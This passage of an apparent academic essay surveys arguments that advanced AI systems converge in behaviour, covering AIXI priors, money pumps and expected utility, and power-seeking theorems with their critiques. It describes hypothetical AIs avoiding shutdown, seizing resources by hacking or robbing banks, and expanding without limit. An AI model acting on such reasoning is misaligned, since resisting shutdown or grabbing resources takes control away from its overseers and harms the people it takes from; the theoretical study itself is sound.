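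Self-modification wouldn't obviously help. A dogmatic agent would expect a successor with a more sensible prior to disobey and be punished, so it would reject the change. Two systems could therefore both converge on AIXI's decision rule yet behave differently forever.

Different priors still allow some convergence. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, whatever its prior, though it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

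### What it costs to explore everything

An agent that explores depends much less on its prior. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names this as one way to fix AIXI's failure to learn the best behaviour. An agent that has tested enough alternatives should discover that the threatened punishment is not real.

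But some threats are real. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value available from its current position:

$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

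Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^*$ is the best possible value from there, and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's own policy. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever. They prove that the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has any recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

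The proof first shows that the agent must keep returning to every sequence of actions it repeatedly has the chance to try. Suppose it has pressed a button five times, with bad results. In some computable environment, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, but a sixth press would bring maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must eventually press the button again. The same argument applies after the sixth press, and to every other such sequence.

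If one of these sequences has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a risk of one in a thousand, this is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Over unlimited time it falls to zero, unless the agent first loses the ability to try the sequence.

A wrecked agent can still satisfy the guarantee, because the best possible value from its current position is also low. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for a weaker guarantee, which only requires the agent to approach the best value on average over time.

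AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward will never start. At the start, trying the risky action once and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, more than always taking the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the reward starts at step 101, the agent never finds out. An agent with a different prior might have waited until step 101 to try the risky action and received the higher reward from then on.

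Agents that keep exploring may all overcome their priors, but in a dangerous environment some are damaged or destroyed. They may last longer if they stop exploring, but differences in their priors can then prevent them from ending as the same program.

The theorem doesn't apply exactly to a machine with fixed memory, because such a machine can't meet the guarantee. For example, one computable environment rewards the agent only for correctly saying whether the current step number is prime, and a machine with fixed memory eventually loses count of the steps. But the survival calculation applies to any agent that keeps repeating a dangerous experiment.

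Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee asks for help less and less often, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee doesn't determine whether Mentees with different mentors would end up alike. If a mentor never tries a risky action, its Mentee may never learn that the action is worthwhile.

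### How much of the conjecture survives

A narrow version of the conjecture is true. Suppose several systems run on identical sealed machines with the same programming language. Each can examine every program that fits, measure its score exactly, and adopt the best one. They use the same test, including the same goal and environment, and break ties in the same way, for example by speed, then length, then alphabetical order. Then they all choose the same program, because a finite list ordered without ties has exactly one item at the top.

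This conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions, and more realistic ones support only the claim that the systems would perform similarly. Leike and Hutter cite a result about environments with a finite number of states in which every mistake is recoverable. In these environments, an agent that maximises expected reward and looks further and further ahead as time passes will approach the best possible performance, even with a dogmatic prior. Systems that share a goal and such an environment would therefore become equally successful. Where only one action is best, they would also tend to choose it, though their code could remain different.

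Even if the programs were identical, the consequences Yampolskiy draws might not follow. He speculates that converged systems in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, because each could perfectly simulate the other. But a program's behaviour depends on the data in its memory, so each system would have to know the other's data as well as its code. Yampolskiy also argues in the same paper that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. A system that tried to perfectly simulate another of equal size would have the same problem.

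He further suggests that the systems' goals would converge, since resources and staying in operation are useful to almost any system. The systems would then share some instrumental goals, but they could still use the resources for different ends. Omohundro's claim about economically rational decisions doesn't require the systems to have the same code or goals.

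## Whether self-improvement leads to economic rationality

Omohundro argues that self-improvement pushes any system, whether it began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover, towards becoming the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected utility. His reason is that making decisions in any other way wastes resources.

### Decisions that waste resources

Everything an agent does uses some space, time, matter or free energy. Omohundro calls a flaw in an agent's decision-making a "vulnerability" if it wastes these resources by the agent's own standards. For example, an agent might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It could drive around the three cities until it ran out of fuel, because it would always prefer the next city to the one it was in.

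Animals can have similar flaws. Omohundro remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this flaw only if shiny bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring the birds had. A self-improving system could look for flaws in advance, including in situations it has never met, and would have a reason to repair each one it found. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) therefore describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to get closer to rationality as they gain resources.

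### Four axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow an agent to be described as maximising expected utility. The options it chooses between may be certain outcomes or gambles. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
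- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when both gambles otherwise give the same thing, and likewise for any other probability above zero and below one.

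A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts because of its own preferences and that is certain to leave it worse off. Bales gives the example of an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Suppose it has an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has an apple again but only 97 cents, and after 100 swaps it has no money left.

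Violating independence can also lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. It has a ticket with an 11% chance of $1 million, and pays a cent to exchange it for one with a 10% chance of $5 million. The draw for the new ticket has two stages, with an 11% chance of passing the first and then a 10-in-11 chance of winning the second. If the agent passes the first stage, it pays another cent to take a certain $1 million instead. Overall, it has paid a cent or two for the same 11% chance of $1 million it started with.

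An agent that plans ahead can avoid these simple money pumps. If the fruit trader knows that only three offers are coming, it can foresee that accepting the carrot will lead it back to the apple. It prefers the banana to the apple, so it stops at the banana. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for such agents.

### From the axioms to expected utility

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, a chess program might prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Continuity, together with the other axioms, ensures that some gamble between a win and a loss is as good to the program as a certain draw. If that gamble has a 60% chance of a win, and a win has a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0, then a draw has a utility of 0.6.

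Now suppose the program can choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of a draw or a loss, and the second gives a 25% chance of a win and a 75% chance of a loss. By independence, the program can replace the draw with the equally good 60% chance of a win. The first gamble then amounts to a 30% chance of a win, so the program prefers it. Every gamble over these outcomes reduces in the same way to a single chance of winning, which is the gamble's expected utility.

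The probabilities in this example are known, as they are in roulette. In a horse race, the agent has to estimate them itself, and its estimates can be inconsistent too. Suppose it thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20, and the agent will collect only a dollar whichever horse wins.

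Omohundro concludes that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave like a rational economic agent. An agent can become one without accepting the axioms as principles, because it can learn from its losses which preferences to change.

### Dividing resources among the parts

Omohundro also derives a rule for dividing limited resources, which he calls the resource balance principle. A system has divided a resource in the best way when a little more of it would add the same expected utility wherever the system put it. For example, if a body would benefit more from extra space for the heart than for the lungs, it would do better with a larger heart and smaller lungs.

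Suppose a system has 100 units of memory to divide between two modules. The first contributes $3\ln x$ to expected utility when it has $x$ units, and the second contributes $\ln y$ when it has $y$ units. Extra memory adds expected utility at a rate of $3/x$ per unit in the first module and $1/y$ in the second. Expected utility is highest when these rates are equal, which happens at $x = 3y$, so the first module should get 75 units and the second 25.

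| Split | Return on extra memory, first module | Return on extra memory, second module | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 15.65 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 16.17 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 15.80 |

The split with equal returns is the best one here because each module benefits less and less from extra memory. If the modules contributed $x^2$ and $y^2$ instead, a split of 50 and 50 would still equalize the returns, but its total of 5,000 would be the lowest possible. Giving all the memory to one module would produce 10,000.

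The principle also applies to what a system remembers, which matters a lot when its memory is fixed in size. Omohundro suggests that it would store in full a lesson about avoiding tigers, compress less useful memories, and forget experiences that will never be relevant again. Systems with different goals or surroundings could therefore follow the same principle but store very different things.

### Preferences without a money pump

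According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent will pay one cent to remove any risk of someone's death, however small. This preference violates continuity, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, since the payment might prevent a death. A system that looks only for wasted resources therefore has no reason to change it.

A single utility number can't represent the preferences of an agent that considers money only when its options carry equal risks of death. Representing them takes something like a ranked list of priorities, with avoiding death above money. With finite resources, though, the agent might act as if avoiding death were its only priority, because it can nearly always spend a little more on reducing that risk.

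Completeness is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incomparable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. For example, an AI that runs a museum might have no preference between a painting and a fossil, even if $100 were added to the painting. If it were indifferent between the two, the extra $100 would make it prefer the painting. A trader could try to exploit this by giving the AI the fossil for its painting, then offering the painting back for the fossil and $100. If the AI accepts both trades, it has its painting again but has lost $100.

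Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects such arguments for completeness when applied to AI. An agent can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the museum AI has given up the painting, it will refuse any trade that would leave it with the painting and $100 less, and it can do this without having to decide whether the painting is better than the fossil.

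This rule takes little memory. For a million possible options, one bit each is enough to record which ones the agent has turned down, or 125 kilobytes in total. If every swap uses energy, the rule also prevents endless swapping, since the agent would get the painting back with less energy than it had before. A self-improving system could therefore fix this vulnerability without closing the gap in its preferences.

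Bales suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, not to describe how it makes decisions. Whether or not he is right, the argument for continuity still has a gap.

### Repairs that cost too much

An inconsistent agent may do well for a long time. Bales gives the example of a company board that votes on three plans, X, Y and Z:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
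|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. Many companies decide this way in a highly competitive environment, presumably because such cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

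To exploit a cycle, someone must know about it, want to take advantage of it, and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person might find it easier to lie, which also works on perfectly consistent agents. *AI prediction case study 5* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh) adds that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't usually lose money repeatedly through blatant exploitation. An AI that could keep its losses this small would have little reason to become fully rational.

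The repair can also look like a mistake to the system making it. To remove the fruit trader's cycle, a system has to give up at least one of its three preferences. If it reverses its preference for apples over carrots, its successor will pay to exchange an apple for a carrot, which the present system considers a bad trade. Another system with the same cycle might change a different preference, so the two could repair the same flaw and end up with different preferences.

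Armstrong and colleagues see a further risk in replacing a loose collection of values with a utility function. A maximiser will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values might sensibly decide not to turn them into a utility function.

Calculating expected utilities also takes a lot of computation, because each yes-or-no fact in a system's description of the world doubles the number of states it has to consider. A system can use a coarser description or an approximation, but then some of its choices may be inconsistent.

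Omohundro accepts this limit. Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from his company, includes the line "Full rationality is too expensive". The slides instead describe a rational designer choosing a program for a limited machine. In slightly simplified notation, the designer looks for

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M \in C} \sum_h P(h \mid M)\,U(h)$$

where $C$ is the set of programs that meet the limits on memory and time, $h$ is a possible history of the world, and $P(h \mid M)$ is its probability if the machine runs program $M$. The best program in $C$ need not contain any probabilities or utilities. For a thermostat with almost no memory, it might just be a single fixed rule. With more memory, the best program might also learn when people come home.

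In a self-improving system, the designer is the present version and $M$ is its successor. But the present version has limited resources too, so it may not find the best program in $C$.

A self-improving AI may not come steadily closer to full rationality as it gains resources, although Omohundro expects it to. Bales points to evidence that humans violate the axioms, while many other animals at least approximately satisfy them. One explanation is that more intelligent beings notice more distinctions and develop more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. This evidence is only suggestive, because a self-improving AI might be able to rewrite its preferences more directly than people can.

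### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Even if every self-improving system maximised expected utility, we could not predict its behaviour from that fact alone. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else.

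We can redescribe the fruit trader in the same way. Bales suggests that it might value a banana most at time 1, a carrot at time 2, and an apple at time 3. On this description, it paid three cents for exactly the sequence of fruit it wanted.

The description fails if the trader cares only about what it has at the end. Let $U(\text{apple}, 100)$ be the utility of having an apple and 100 cents. To explain the three swaps, the utilities would have to satisfy

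$$U(\text{apple},97) > U(\text{carrot},98) > U(\text{banana},99) > U(\text{apple},100)$$

But then the trader would prefer an apple and 97 cents to an apple and 100 cents, which is impossible if it also values money. Omohundro's argument can therefore rule out some behaviour only if we assume the system has a certain kind of goal.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies to Shah that a system's internal preferences matter as well as its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend.

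If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these differently in each decision, it has wasted the user's money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence of purchases ideal. The assistant therefore has a reason to change. Grace expects it to start weighing money and membership more consistently, rather than to start valuing strange sequences of purchases. It would then pursue its original aims more effectively.

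Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. Her reply works best for systems that already care about outcomes, and evidence that a system does so has to come from how people build and train it. Bales suggests one could also argue that advanced AIs will have fairly simple utility functions, since these are easier to compute.

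### Scarce energy and plentiful time

How much a system gains from removing waste depends on what it can run out of. A sealed machine with a permanent power supply may lose nothing by repeating the same loop of actions for a while. If its only goal is to prove a theorem eventually, a billion wasted years make no difference, as long as it doesn't stay in the loop forever. Unlimited time therefore removes one of the losses Omohundro's argument depends on, unless the system's goal favours finishing sooner.

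The argument is stronger for a system with a finite stock of energy, because every joule it wastes is gone for good. But finding and repairing a flaw uses energy too. If the flaw wastes $c$ joules each time it affects a decision, and the system expects this to happen $n$ more times, a repair that costs $F$ joules saves energy only if

$$nc > F$$

A long-lived system could have reason to remove tiny flaws from its routine decisions and still keep larger ones that rarely matter. For example, a repair that uses 1,000 joules is worthwhile for a flaw that wastes a thousandth of a joule two million times, but not for one that wastes 100 joules in a situation that will arise only five times.

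This supports a weaker claim, which Bales also finds plausible, that pressure to avoid exploitation would push advanced AI towards behaving like a consistent agent, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. An observer could reasonably expect a system with finite energy and a goal that concerns outcomes to waste less and less energy in its routine decisions. The observer would still need to know the system's goal to predict how it would use the energy it saved.

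## How resource acquisition shapes long-run behaviour

A rational system can make its energy last longer by wasting less, but it might do better to acquire more. Resource acquisition is the standard example of behavioural convergence, since a chess machine and a theorem-prover could both benefit from another power station despite their different goals. It also determines what "finite resources" means for a system that can grow. The limit might be one data centre or a large part of the observable universe.

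### Why most goals need matter and energy

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, includes resource acquisition among the tendencies he expects in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argues that more of them would help with almost any goal. For example, a chess robot would play better with more computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it might break into computers or rob banks. Omohundro adds that it would prefer to get resources sooner, because it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them.

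A planner acquires resources because doing so serves its aims, so the argument doesn't require an urge to acquire them, though the word "drive" may suggest one. Similarly, Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that people with very different aims all fill out tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do so.

An agent has a reason to seek more computing power only if it can tell that the extra power would improve its choices. Some mathematical definitions of a rational agent assume that it always finds the best action, so in the agent's own model a faster processor would change nothing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes agents that model themselves, including their limited computers, and can therefore estimate how much an upgrade would help. For example, if such an agent notices that it wins 60% of its chess games with one minute per move and 70% with two, it can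 work out roughly how much a second processor would improve its play.

### How far expansion would go

Bostrom thinks an AI without rivals would probably keep acquiring hardware even after it had enough to run comfortably. It could use the surplus to run faster or for longer, to make backups, or to build defences. Getting more would also become easier as its technology improved. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so a single successful launch could eventually spread probes through a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to plan better and to protect the planet.

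An impatient AI may reject long trips and still keep expanding. Suppose it values a benefit 1% less for each year it has to wait, and a probe uses 1 unit of resources and gains 10 units a century later. At launch, the gain is worth $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$ units, so the probe is worth sending. The same is true of a launch a hundred million years from now, because the delay reduces the present value of the resources used and gained by the same factor. A 300-year trip would not be worthwhile, since its gain would be worth only about 0.5 units at launch.

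On Bostrom's account, resource acquisition would produce a sphere of machinery that grows until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything further away out of reach. He makes exceptions for AIs that lack easy ways to acquire resources and for those that face rivals of similar strength, which may already have taken the available resources. He also warns that the AI's specific actions would remain hard to predict, because it might acquire resources in ways nobody has thought of.

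### A theorem about patient agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. Its agent moves between finitely many states, each with a fixed reward, and follows the best possible policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a higher $\gamma$ makes the agent more patient.

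For example, suppose the agent can either move immediately to a state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step forever, or take ten unrewarded steps to reach one that gives 0.9. With discount factor $\gamma$, the second option is better only if $0.9\gamma^{10} > 0.8$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.988.

The case closest to unlimited patience is an agent that maximises its average reward over all time. If it gets nothing for the first $m$ steps and $r$ per step after that, its average over $N$ steps is

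$$\frac{(N-m)\,r}{N}$$

which approaches $r$ as $N$ grows, whatever $m$ is. A billion years spent building power stations would cost this agent nothing. If its environment is deterministic, a fixed policy eventually takes it into a cycle, as in the finite machines discussed earlier, and only the rewards in that cycle matter.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single state that it can never leave. The right door leads to a room from which it can enter any one of three such states. If the rewards of the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Three of the states are behind the right door, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

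With $n$ states behind the right door, the probability that the agent chooses that door is $n/(n+1)$. For a thousand states, this is about 99.9%, but each of those states has only about a 0.1% chance of being the best. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's goal could therefore predict its choice of door with near certainty but would have almost no idea which state it would end up in.

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the rewards to be independent. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. If the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 assignments, and the 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them. They call one set of long-run outcomes larger than another if it contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled. If neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options, at least as many assignments make it optimal to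 end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

Designers often represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so under most assignments of reward to states, an agent that maximises average reward does better by avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. An optimal player would usually avoid dying immediately even if the game rewarded arbitrary states instead of using its normal scoring.

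Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward in that state and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting there. The average $E$ is over possible reward functions. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

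None of this proves that an AI would gather energy or matter. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem about average reward also covers only where an agent ends up, not the path it takes. In one of their examples, visiting a high-power state is a detour for most reward functions.

### The trouble with counting states

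Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. All activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If the left door led to five dream states, going left would be optimal with probability 5/8.

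Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. If the agent would choose Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by providing a Dreamland. If it would treat all the dream states as roughly equivalent, then the number of states doesn't show much about what it would choose.

The second option seems right, and it weakens the original example too. If the three states behind the right door differ only in the colour of the walls, and the agent doesn't care about colour, then there are only two outcomes that differ to the agent, and the probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

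Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards reveals much about an actual agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem is most useful for predicting an agent whose goals are completely unknown, and people who have trained a system should know something about its goals.

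### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Resources can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try for it because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, stockpiling resources would only delay an AI told to fetch milk as soon as possible.

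Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are random and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the AI's desires the same, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better technology or resources. Choices that allow more choices later may also bring more resources, but they need not.

However, comparing individual plans can miss a tendency that many plans share. In the two-door example, each of the four end states is as likely as any other to be the better of a pair, but three of the four plans begin by going right. Similarly, if most long plans begin with building power stations, most random goals might favour building them, even though no particular plan is likely to be the best. Gallow has replied to critics that it matters how the agent plans. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start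 and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" one makes a new decision at each step. Because the resolute agent chooses once between complete plans, the number of plans that start with acquiring resources matters directly.

Thorstad also questions how strongly an agent would pursue resources. He is happy to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

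Unlimited time weakens Gallow's point about what an agent gives up to acquire resources, at least for a patient agent, because the time spent matters less when there is plenty of it. But it does not remove an agent's scruples. An AI that dislikes taking things from people has no more reason to take them after a million years than on its first day, provided its goals stay the same.

### A limited defence of power-seeking

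Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea without counting states. He describes a situation by the lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first situation than the second.

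Sometimes the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Every agent that cares at all about the outcome will then choose the larger set, because whatever the agent wants, that set contains a lottery it prefers to the best one in the smaller set. Having more energy can come close to this case. An AI with two power stations can usually do whatever it could do with one, by leaving the second switched off, and it may also be able to do everything it wants a little better.

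Such an agent would also take risks for more power. Suppose its expected utility is 0.6 with its present resources and 0.9 with more, and that a failed attempt to get them leaves it with 0. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one third.

But most real choices close off some options while opening others, so the agent's goal matters again. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can work for every kind of random goal. In a four-outcome version of his example, one situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, does better in the first situation, while a demanding agent, which gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0, does better in the second.

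| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcomes if it is easily pleased, or to get the best ones if it is demanding. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't say which situation it would prefer.

Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that unless they already expected to do very well or trying would badly set back their goals. In a world with many agents of similar strength, the argument may predict little. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone else's suggestion,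 each has complete power over the toppings.

The argument that an AI will acquire resources is fairly good when more energy adds options without removing any, and the AI doesn't care how it gets the energy. It is much weaker as a prediction that almost any AI would take everything.

### An AI that could not control its own creation

An AI might also stay small because growing would mean building something it couldn't control. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) models an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants only paperclips starts with no strength and can use resources to get stronger.

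Suppose people hold 1 unit of resources in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1. An AI of strength $s$ can take the $s$ units held by people weaker than it. If reaching that strength uses $s^2/4$ units, each increase gains more than it uses, so the AI goes to 1 and has 0.75 units left for paperclips. If it uses $s^2$ units, increases beyond 1/2 use more than they gain, so the AI stops there and the stronger half of the population keeps its resources.

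Gans then assumes that the paperclip AI can't upgrade itself and can get stronger only by building a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It can still build research AIs, because they have no power to take anything, and it gets its resources through voluntary trade.

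Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist the goal of handing over whatever resources it acquired, the specialist could never be certain it had enough power for the job, so it would keep using resources to get more. He accepts that his result fails if an AI can upgrade itself and remain committed to its original goal, but leaves open whether it could. This is close to the problem that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proofs, except that those agents may refuse a loyal successor, while Gans's AI refuses one it expects to be disloyal.

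The result also requires the AI to be nearly certain that it would lose control. Suppose it can make a million paperclips with its present resources, or $10^{30}$ with what a loyal specialist could bring it. Even if the chance of loyalty is one in a billion, switching the specialist on gives an expected $10^{21}$ paperclips. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would switch it on, whereas one that wants exactly a million would have little reason to.

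### When nothing is left to take

Expansion must eventually end, either at a rival's territory or at the distance beyond which nothing is reachable. The system then has a fixed stock of energy, which it can use to maintain what it has, use to pursue its goal, or save.

How quickly a system should spend its resources depends on its goal and on how efficiently it expects to use them later. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of energy, uses 1 unit a year to maintain itself, and can turn each remaining unit into one paperclip. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it should spend the energy quickly, because each year it waits leaves enough for one fewer paperclip. But if it expects paperclips to take half as much energy a century from now, it should wait, because it could then make 1,800 instead of at most 1,000. If its goal is instead to keep an existing paperclip safe for as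 long as possible, it should make no more and use all its energy to maintain itself for 1,000 years.

Average reward can't predict how this system will behave. Once the energy is gone, the system stays run down forever, and an average over unlimited time depends only on that final state. If every run-down state has the same reward, all the system's policies have the same average reward. The average-reward results are therefore informative only for an agent with a permanent power supply, or as an approximation for one with a very long but limited future.

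### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that an advanced civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible would gather resources early and save them, staying dormant until the universe was much colder. They offer this as a possible reason nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

Their argument relies on Landauer's principle, which implies that erasing a bit of information can take less energy at lower temperatures. The background temperature of space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At the lowest temperature it is expected to reach, the same energy would allow about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. Krauss and Starkman's limit on total computation would still apply, but a civilisation that used its energy today would reach only a minute fraction of that limit.

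An AI that saves its resources to compute later would have to be extremely reliable, though. In the far future, the expansion of the universe will cool the background radiation by about one part in 17 billion each year, so another year of waiting increases how much computing the AI can do by that fraction. Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of losing all the saved resources is below about 1 in 17 billion a year.

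In their *Comment on "The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox"*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the hypothesis's physical argument. They point out that it assumes a computer can get rid of its waste only by releasing heat into the cosmic background. Much of today's universe is far from its most disordered state, so there are many other places to put the waste. A computer can swap one bit of its own disorder for one bit of order elsewhere, at any time and at any background temperature.

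A computer can, for example, use blank memory to clear unwanted data, in principle without using energy. It swaps an unwanted bit for a zero stored in a spare memory cell, and the spare cell then holds the unwanted bit. The number of swaps it can make depends on the number of blank cells, not on the temperature of space.

If Bennett and colleagues are right, and their argument looks sound, the factor of $10^{30}$ disappears. The total amount of order within reach then limits computing, and waiting doesn't add to it. A system maximising its computing would still have a reason to gather matter early, before stars burned their fuel and distant galaxies moved out of reach. But it would gain nothing by leaving the matter unused, and even a tiny risk of losing it would favour using it sooner.

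### Goals that can be satisfied

Both sides of that dispute assume an insatiable goal, which more resources could always serve better, such as making as many paperclips or computing as many digits of π as possible. A satiable goal has a point beyond which nothing more helps. An AI with such a goal might seem likely to stop acquiring resources by itself, long before they ran out.

Bostrom argues that an AI may keep acquiring resources even if its goal is limited. Suppose its goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might assign a one in ten chance to having miscounted. One check could reduce that chance to one in a hundred, and another to one in a thousand, but it would never reach zero. If the AI gives no weight to the time and resources that checking uses, it has a reason to keep checking forever and to acquire resources for more checks.

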